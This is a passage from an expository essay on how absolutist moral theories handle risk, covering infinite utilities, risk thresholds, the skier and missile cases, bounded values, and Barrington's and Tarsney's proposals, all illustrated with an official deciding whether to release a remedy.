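But suppose Alex is almost certain that the thief is fit and not nasty. Fleeing would then almost certainly get Alex injured, while co-operating would leave him unhurt. He must still flee if there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the thief is nasty and flabby. This excessive caution comes from the preferences themselves, so representing them by ratios doesn't remove it.

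### Is there always a bigger infinity?

Hájek has a different objection to the richer systems. Pascal thought of salvation as the best possible thing, so nothing could improve it. The symbol +∞ fits this view because adding 1 to it changes nothing. But ω + 1 is greater than ω. Worse, ω² is infinitely larger than ω, just as ω is infinitely larger than 1, and ω³ is infinitely larger again. Ordered lists have the same problem, since a third entry could always outrank the first two.

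Hájek concludes that defenders of the wager face a dilemma. If halving the value of salvation leaves it unchanged, then tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering. If halving it makes a difference, as in the richer systems, then something else could be so good that salvation is negligible beside it.

Chen and Rubio reply that Hájek takes the numbers too seriously. If an apple is worth 1 and salvation is worth ω, we could represent the same preferences by assigning ω to the apple and ω² to salvation. So the existence of the number ω² doesn't mean that anything is, or could be, infinitely better than salvation. That would require an option that the person infinitely prefers to salvation, and if there were one, every accurate representation would have to include it. They also doubt that it is rational to be indifferent between salvation and salvation plus an apple.

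This reply is convincing if the numbers only have to represent somebody's preferences, but it doesn't give Pascal a number that means "nothing could be better". Bartha thinks relative utilities do better, because they can make salvation infinitely good relative to every earthly outcome without placing it on a scale that continues above it. Lehmann's way of ranking hyperreals also achieves part of what Hájek calls "seemingly impossible", since H + 1 ties with H and H/2 ranks below H, but 2H still ranks above H.

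The official has less reason than Pascal to worry about Hájek's dilemma, because she doesn't believe that killing one person is the worst possible act. Killing two is worse, and she wants −2ω to be lower than −ω.

She has to decide how many levels of infinity her morality has. If she thinks torturing someone is infinitely worse than killing, torture has utility −ω². Swamping then reappears one level up, because a one-in-a-billion chance of torturing someone outweighs the certainty of killing a hundred people.

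This is a particular problem when she is uncertain which moral theory is true. A theory that she almost completely rejects still outweighs any finite benefit if it assigns −ω to releasing a remedy. But two absolute theories no longer tie. Suppose she gives 10% credence to a theory that forbids releasing the remedy and 0.0001% to a theory that forbids withholding it. If each theory assigns −ω to violating it, releasing scores −0.1ω and withholding scores −0.000001ω, so she withholds, as the more credible theory requires. But if the less credible theory assigns −ω² instead, she has to release the remedy.

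If a theory's own ranking is the same whether its worst violation has a disutility of ω or ω², that ranking doesn't determine which number to use.

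## Can an absolute prohibition tolerate small risks?

An official who gives the probability of killing strict priority over benefit must always choose the option least likely to kill. Most people who accept an absolute prohibition on killing don't live like this. They drive to work, and they see nothing wrong in releasing a useful remedy with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody. The obvious way to model them is with a threshold t. If the probability that a remedy kills is above t, the official must not release it, whatever the benefit. Below t, she weighs benefits in the ordinary way.

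Setting a limit on acceptable risk raises the question of where the limit comes from. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why there should be nothing wrong with a 27% chance of breaking a promise if a 28% chance is forbidden. Few people reject speed limits for being arbitrary in this way, but speed limits are conventions, and absolute prohibitions aren't supposed to be.

### Two skiers

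Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's best-known objection to thresholds adds to their avalanche case a second skier, who threatens another ten people. As before, you may shoot a murderer but not an innocent skier. Suppose the limit is 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

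1 − 0.96² = 0.0784,

or 7.84%, which is above the limit. So you may do each of two things but not both.

Lowering the limit on permitted risk only delays the problem. An official who releases seventeen remedies, each with a 4% chance of killing someone, has an even chance of killing at least one person. If each remedy has a one-in-a-million chance, it takes about 700,000 releases to reach the same overall risk.

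A defender of thresholds could say that the limit applies to single acts, not to series of them. Jackson and Smith respond by imagining a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. This single act has a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, which is over the limit, so on the defender's view he may shoot both skiers only if he uses two bullets.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that constraints protect individuals, so the limit should apply to each potential victim separately. Each skier faces a 4% chance of being shot while innocent, whether the marksman uses one bullet or two. The 7.84% figure is the chance that at least one of them is innocent, and neither skier bears that risk himself. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch also remarked that hardly any secular deontologists today are absolutists, although Tarsney thinks Huemer has found a credible list of them.

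The reply works well for the skiers but badly for the official. Suppose a remedy is certain to kill exactly one of the million people who take it, and nobody can tell which. Each patient's risk is one in a million, so a limit of 5% per patient would let her release it. But by releasing it she would knowingly kill an innocent person to cure headaches, which she thought she must never do.

Tarsney's own solution, which he calls Minimalism, is to assess the risk of each choice separately. A combination of choices is permissible if each choice in it is, whatever their combined risk. He argues that this suits deontologists, who already refuse to break a rule now to stop themselves from breaking it more often later. On this view, the marksman with one bullet makes two choices, whether to shoot the first skier and whether to shoot the second, and carries out both with one movement.

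But suppose the marksman can't shoot the skiers separately, and has to shoot both or neither. Now he has only one choice, with a risk of 7.84%, so he must let twenty people die. He could have saved all of them if he had also had the option of saving only ten. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. He thinks, however, that any absolutist who tolerates some risk will have to accept something at least as bad, and he supports this with a series of small steps:

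1. An agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. If so, a thousand agents may each do this, for different groups of people. (The chance that at least one innocent person dies is now about 99.996%.)
3. If so, one agent may do it a thousand times in her life.
4. If so, she may do all thousand acts at once.
5. If so, she may do them by pressing a single master button.
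6. If so, she may press the master button even if she has no separate buttons.
7. If so, she may press it even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. If so, she may press it even if she knows their names.

By the end of the argument, the official may kill ten innocent people for certain to save ten thousand, so absolutism is false. Tarsney thinks the sixth step is the least implausible one for an absolutist to reject. Rejecting it would mean that the official may send a risky remedy to a thousand districts by a thousand separate decisions, but may not send it to all of them if she must choose between the whole country and nowhere.

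### Dividing one risk into several

Another kind of threshold applies to outcomes. The official ignores every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and calculates expected utility from the rest. She can still assign −∞ to a killing, because a sufficiently improbable killing is left out of the sum.

Barrington objects that the verdict then depends on how the risk is divided. In Barrington's example, Boris is the commander whose missile test has a 0.4% chance of hitting a building with 100 civilians inside. A second commander, Doris, has an identical missile, but if hers malfunctions, it is equally likely to hit either of two buildings, one holding 99 people and the other 101. Both commanders ignore outcomes less probable than 0.3%. Boris can't ignore the malfunction, so he must not fire. Doris ignores both of her possible disasters, because each has a probability of only 0.2%, and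 she fires, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.4 in each case.

Doris's situation really does have one more possible outcome than Boris's, so she isn't just redescribing his. A rule about how outcomes should be described therefore wouldn't help. The same method works for much larger risks. If a missile had a 90% chance of hitting one of 301 buildings, all equally likely to be hit and each with a different number of people inside, each disaster would have a probability just below 0.3%, and a commander could ignore them all.

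Lowering the limit when there are more outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Barrington describes a third commander, Morris, whose missile has a chance of malfunctioning slightly below the limit of 0.3%, so he may fire. Suppose he will also receive one of a thousand different prizes, chosen at random, if the test succeeds. Each successful outcome then has a probability below 0.1%. If the limit stays at 0.3%, Morris ignores every outcome. If it falls far enough for him to consider the successes, he must also consider the malfunction, and so must refuse to fire, even though the only change is that he might win a prize.

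Ignoring an outcome also means ignoring how its probability varies. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician ignores risks below one in 500,000. A vaccine dose has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient, and adding a chemical that turns it pink raises that chance to one in a million. Both risks are below the limit, so she is indifferent between the two doses. She could move the limit between the two risks, but she would have to move it again if a still safer dose became available. The original dose, which she had been willing to use, would then become worse than not vaccinating.

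### Risk as abnormality

Smith agrees that ignoring improbable outcomes causes trouble, but still wants to let people ignore some risks. He starts with ordered lists of utilities, in which deaths come first and headaches second, and adds a rule for leaving out negligible outcomes. In his test case, one of ten million identical pills is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. If outcomes less likely than one in five million count as negligible, you may give one of the pills to a friend with a headache.

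Suppose ten of the ten million pills are poisoned. If "my friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and you can ignore all ten. But if you also count each painkiller separately, all ten million outcomes are below the limit, and you have none left to calculate an expected utility from.

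Lee-Stronach tried to prevent this in *Moral priorities under risk* by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most probable outcome, which can never be negligible. Smith replies that dividing the outcomes more finely would still change the verdicts.

He thinks the problem is that probability can be divided indefinitely. Someone who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward might have an 80% chance of infection, but only a tiny chance in any particular second. If they ignore the risk in each of the 3,600 seconds, they ignore the entire 80% risk.

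Smith therefore adds a measure he calls normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be, or how much explanation it would need. If a sober driver with a well-maintained car kills somebody on a short trip, there must be some special explanation, such as brake failure. No special explanation is needed if an unprotected visitor catches a disease in a quarantine ward, or if he catches it in one particular second. The abnormality of an outcome, written ab, is a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity for the impossible, and it obeys the rule

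ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y).

Suppose the official ignores every outcome with an abnormality of at least 3. The abnormality of "X or Y" is the smaller of the abnormalities of X and Y, so it is at least 3 exactly when both of theirs are. She can therefore ignore "X or Y" exactly when she can ignore each of X and Y, and dividing an outcome no longer affects whether she can ignore it. She still weights the remaining outcomes by their probabilities.

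This solves the problem of Boris and Doris, but whether a risk is negligible no longer depends on how small it is. You can't ignore even a single poisoned pill among ten million, because drawing that pill at random would be no more abnormal than drawing any other. You can ignore the risk of a fatal accident on a short drive, though it may be just as probable. A remedy that killed one patient in a billion at random would therefore probably be forbidden, however many headaches it cured. A remedy that could kill only if three careful inspectors all made bizarre mistakes might be permissible, even if it were more likely to kill. Yet many people would think the official should worry more about the second remedy.

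### Lee-Stronach's impossibility result

Lee-Stronach asks more generally what an adequate rule for risky acts would have to do, and proposes five conditions:

- Action Guidance: every act is either permissible or impermissible, and not both.
- Impermissible Risk: some acts are absolutely forbidden although they are not certain to violate the prohibition.
- Permissible Risk: some acts are permissible although they might violate it.
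- Moral Equivalence: morally equivalent acts get the same verdict, including when they are the same conduct described in two ways.
- Moral Dominance: in a forced choice between two acts that do equal good, only the less wrongful one is permissible.

He then considers option absolutism, on which a forbidden act is forbidden because of its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, whatever the alternatives are. His Proposition 1 is that no such theory satisfies the first four conditions. The proof also assumes Moral Separability, which means that each morally relevant feature always contributes the same amount, whatever other features are present. It goes as follows:

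1. Some risks are permissible and others are not, and only the act itself matters, so there must be a limit. It could apply to the probability of killing, the expected number of deaths or some other measure of risk.
2. Take a series of acts that are each below the limit. By Separability, none of them affects whether another is permissible. So the whole series, described as one course of action, is also permissible.
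3. If the series is long enough, it carries as much risk as some forbidden act. So it is forbidden.
4. The series is both permissible and forbidden, which violates Action Guidance.

This is a general form of the skier problem. It shows that measuring risk by expected deaths instead of probability won't remove the contradiction. Tarsney's Minimalism avoids the contradiction by denying that a series of choices is equivalent to one choice with the same total risk.

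Option absolutism also conflicts with Moral Dominance (Proposition 2). Suppose releasing an unstable remedy has a 60% chance of killing someone, locking it away has a 90% chance, and the benefits are the same. If the limit on the risk of killing is 5%, both options are forbidden, but Moral Dominance implies that releasing the remedy is permissible.

A rule that compares the available options avoids both results, because it sets no level of risk that is always forbidden. A 60% chance of killing is wrong if the official can safely withhold the remedy, and right if her only alternative has a 90% chance. The first step of the proof therefore fails. Lexical priority is such a rule. If the official always minimises the expected number of people she kills, she also gets consistent answers about series. The expected number for a series is the sum of those for its parts, so if her choices don't affect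 one another, minimising each part also minimises the total.

Lee-Stronach proves that lexical priority satisfies all five conditions. But that rule required the official to stay in her chair, so satisfying the conditions isn't enough to make a rule adequate. The weak condition is Permissible Risk, which requires only that some risky act be permissible. Lexical priority satisfies it because sometimes every option is risky and she has to choose one. The rule still forbids her from taking any extra risk for the sake of a benefit.

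### A limit that follows from the utilities

An official can do better by keeping ordinary expected utility and limiting the value of benefits. The finite function for yes-or-no prohibitions gave a remedy b/(1 + b) for its benefit and subtracted K if it killed someone. If the remedy kills with probability p, its expected utility is

b/(1 + b) − Kp,

and withholding scores 0. Since b/(1 + b) is always less than 1, releasing can be right only if Kp is less than 1, which means that p is below 1/K. This is true however large b is. If K is 100, no benefit can justify a risk of 1% or more.

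Below that limit, releasing is better than withholding if b is greater than Kp/(1 − Kp). Measuring b in millions of cured headaches gives:

| Probability of killing | Headaches that must be exceeded (K = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0.11 million |
| 0.5% | 1 million |
| 0.9% | 9 million |
| 0.99% | 99 million |
| 1% or more | no number is enough |

Here the limit follows from the values the official gives to benefits and killings, so she doesn't add it to her theory. The required benefit rises gradually as the risk approaches 1%, and a lower risk is always better. Dividing a risk makes no difference. If Boris and Doris subtract K for each death, their missiles have the same expected penalty of 0.4K.

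Any K of at least 1 gives the same ranking when outcomes are certain, but K = 100 allows risks up to 1%, while K = 1,000,000 allows them only up to one in a million. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, argues more generally that absolutist theories don't determine their own decision-theoretic representations. He thinks critics have missed this, and that almost all absolutist theories can give plausible verdicts about risk.

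Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach defend bounded values in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*. An obvious objection is that one person's cure shouldn't matter less because other people are cured too. In later work, Lee-Stronach replies by rejecting Separability. He argues that the value of doing good depends partly on whether you wrong someone in the process, and compares this with Kant's view that a good will is the condition of every other good. If you torture a child to make a city happy, the city's happiness does little or nothing to justify what you did.

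This is a plausible reason to discount benefits that come from wrongdoing, but it doesn't explain why the second million headaches should count for less than the first million when one remedy cures them all with the same risk.

The bound also brings back a version of the accumulation problem. Suppose two remedies each cure nine million headaches and have a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Considered alone, each scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the official releases it. If she considers them together, the benefit is 18/19, or about 0.95, and the penalty is 100 × 0.01 = 1, for a total of about −0.05, so she withholds both. If she decides on them in turn and counts the first remedy's cures when she considers the second, the second adds only about 0.05 in benefits and she must refuse it.

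Barrington gives a more striking example, adapted from Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn. Gary runs a charity and will save five million lives by getting to work. He can take his usual car or pay one dollar more for a car that removes enough carbon from the air to save one additional life. Suppose saving one life is worth a million units, a dollar is worth one unit, and the total value of saving lives cannot exceed five million units. Saving the five million lives already provides almost all of that value, so saving one more is worth less than a dollar, and Gary should keep the dollar.

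Deaths can accumulate in the same way. If the official thinks that no number of killings could justify torturing somebody, she must also put an upper limit on the total penalty for killings. With a total penalty of 200n/(1 + n) for n killings, the first killing adds 100 but the millionth adds much less than the value of curing one headache, which is a serious problem for someone whose main concern was not to kill people.

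### Filtering before maximising

Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, separates duties from benefits. Each outcome has a duty value, which measures how well the agent keeps her duties in it. The agent then follows two steps:

1. Discard every act with an expected duty value below a fixed limit, whatever its benefits.
2. Among the remaining acts, choose the one with the highest expected value, counting duties and benefits together.

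In Barrington's example, a killing has a duty value of −10 million, a broken promise has −10,000, and the limit is −1,000. The agent must therefore reject any act with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone, or more than a 10% chance of breaking a promise.

Suppose the official assigns a killing a duty value of −100 and sets the limit at −1. She still rejects all risks above 1%, but she can now count every headache equally and score the remaining remedies at b − 100p. A remedy that cures two million headaches with a 0.9% risk scores 1.1, so she releases it. She would have needed more than nine million cures with the bounded function.

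Barrington tests theories of absolutism against five requirements, most of them illustrated by Gary's choice of car:

- Unacceptable Risk: no benefit can justify a large enough risk of violating a duty. Gary may not drive a very dangerous car to work.
- Acceptable Risk: benefits can justify a small enough risk. He may drive a safe car.
- Violation Variance: more severe violations count for more. He should avoid a car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it crashed, even if it is no more likely to crash than the safe one.
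- Risk Variance: more probable violations count for more. If a self-driving car is safer and otherwise identical, he should prefer it.
- Precedence: higher duties take priority over lower ones. He should pay a dollar to save an additional life.

By his count, the bounded approach fails only on Precedence, while theories that use −∞ or ignore small probabilities fail on others. Filtered Maximization satisfies all five. With several levels of duty, each level gets its own filter, and the lower filters also count the higher duties. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington proposes absolute constraints for AI systems too, using a simpler model that rounds off small expected violations.

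The cost is that the official no longer maximises expected utility. Barrington shows that his theory violates independence, using a choice between these two acts:

| | 94% | 4% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | Good outcome | Bad outcome, no killing | Killing |
| Act B | Good outcome | Killing | Killing |

A killing has a duty value of −100, and this time the limit is −5. Act A has an expected duty value of −2 and passes the filter, while B has −6 and fails it. Both acts lead to a killing in the last column, so independence implies that this column shouldn't affect the choice. But without the column, B's chance of killing falls to about 4.1%, so B passes the filter, and the agent should choose it if the bad outcome is bad enough. Barrington thinks absolutists should accept this violation of independence, since a shared risk can help determine whether the total risk is too high.

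He says the theory keeps the continuity axiom, but this seems to be a mistake. Suppose a remedy has a risk of exactly 1% and a large benefit, so the official prefers it to withholding. Mixing this remedy with any chance of a certain killing, however small, exceeds the 1% limit, so she ranks every such mixture below withholding. Continuity requires at least one of these mixtures to be exactly as good as withholding.

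Filtered Maximization also violates dominance, since it can require an act that turns out worse whatever the facts are. Barrington imagines that you are pointing a gun at Amber, with a 1% chance that it will fire if you pull the trigger. If it would fire, pulling the trigger kills Amber, and not pulling it lets many other people die. If it wouldn't fire, pulling the trigger only frightens her. An absolutist who knew whether the gun would fire would never pull the trigger. But a 1% risk can pass the filter, and if enough people might die, the theory requires pulling the trigger.

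Barrington doubts that absolutists can avoid this. He thinks that if the many deaths depended on some other event with a 1% probability, they would clearly be right to pull the trigger, and that it can't matter which event it is. Under the bounded function with K = 100, however, a 1% chance of killing Amber lowers an action's utility by 1, while a 1% chance of saving any number of people raises it by less than 0.01, so the official refuses in both versions. The two theories differ on whether a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify an equal chance of killing someone.

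The last violation is the hardest to defend. Suppose a remedy is certain to kill somebody but cures more than 100 million headaches. The official is forbidden to release it, but she could toss seven coins and release it only if they all land heads. The chance of a killing is then 1 in 128, or about 0.8%, which passes the filter, and the expected benefit is greater than the expected penalty. She should therefore toss the coins, even though one of the two possible acts is forbidden. Barrington finds this difficult to justify and suspects that every absolutist has the same problem. But the bounded function avoids it, because it gives releasing the remedy a negative score, and a 1-in-128 chance of a negative score is still worse than withholding.

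Lee-Stronach's result also applies to Filtered Maximization, because its limit applies to each act on its own. Two remedies that each carry a 0.6% risk pass the 1% filter separately but fail it together. If every available act fails the filter, Filtered Maximization gives the official no guidance, as Barrington acknowledges. For his simpler rounding model, Barrington suggests allowing less risk to someone who has already taken some. An official near the end of her career might then have to refuse a remedy that her newly appointed colleague may release, which is the consequence Tarsney considered implausible in the third step of his argument.

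### Stochastic dominance

In his main proposal, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle that almost everyone accepts. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely.

For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, so it doesn't dominate the first in the ordinary sense. But both tickets have the same chance of paying at least $1, and only the second can pay $2, so the second stochastically dominates the first. Someone who cares only about money seems to have no reason to choose the first ticket.

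Now suppose Tarsney may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house, but can't remember. He also has tickets to a big game, which he would enjoy more. He gives keeping a promise +∞ and breaking one −∞. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. With a 50% chance that he promised:

| Value of at least | −∞ | 5 | 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
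| Going to the game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely to reach every level, so he must paint. If the chance that he promised falls to 49%, going to the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, while painting has only a 49% chance. Neither option then dominates the other, so stochastic dominance allows him to go. The threshold of exactly 50% follows from the method and doesn't have to be chosen. Because the method compares probabilities without adding up utilities, infinite values don't outweigh all the others or produce undefined sums. Replacing the infinities with 9,001 and −9,001 gives the same threshold.

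A threshold of 50% is far too lenient for killing. Tarsney agrees that a judge shouldn't ignore a 49% chance that she is punishing an innocent person. He presents stochastic dominance as a minimum requirement, which absolutists may supplement with stricter rules. But they would still need a reason to prefer one stricter limit to another, which was their original problem. Smith's rule is too strict, since it would probably forbid a remedy that killed one patient in a billion at random.

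Even the 50% limit depends on assigning +∞ to keeping the promise. In the remedy case, suppose withholding a remedy is worth 0, whether it is deadly or harmless, and releasing a harmless one is worth 1. Releasing a remedy that might be harmless then has some chance of reaching 1, while withholding it has none, so stochastic dominance forbids releasing a remedy only if it is certain to kill. To get a 50% limit, the official has to treat withholding a deadly remedy as an infinitely valuable achievement, whereas most absolutists would say she had merely done nothing wrong.

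Tarsney has a way to avoid this assumption. If the agent is very uncertain about other things that affect the value of every option equally, this background uncertainty can make one option stochastically dominate another when it otherwise would not. It is then enough to assign negative value to violating the constraint, without assigning positive value to complying. The limit can be arbitrarily close to zero, and it is stricter for more serious violations. But it now depends on how uncertain the agent is about matters unrelated to the remedy, so two officials with the same principles and the same evidence about the remedy's dangers could have different limits.
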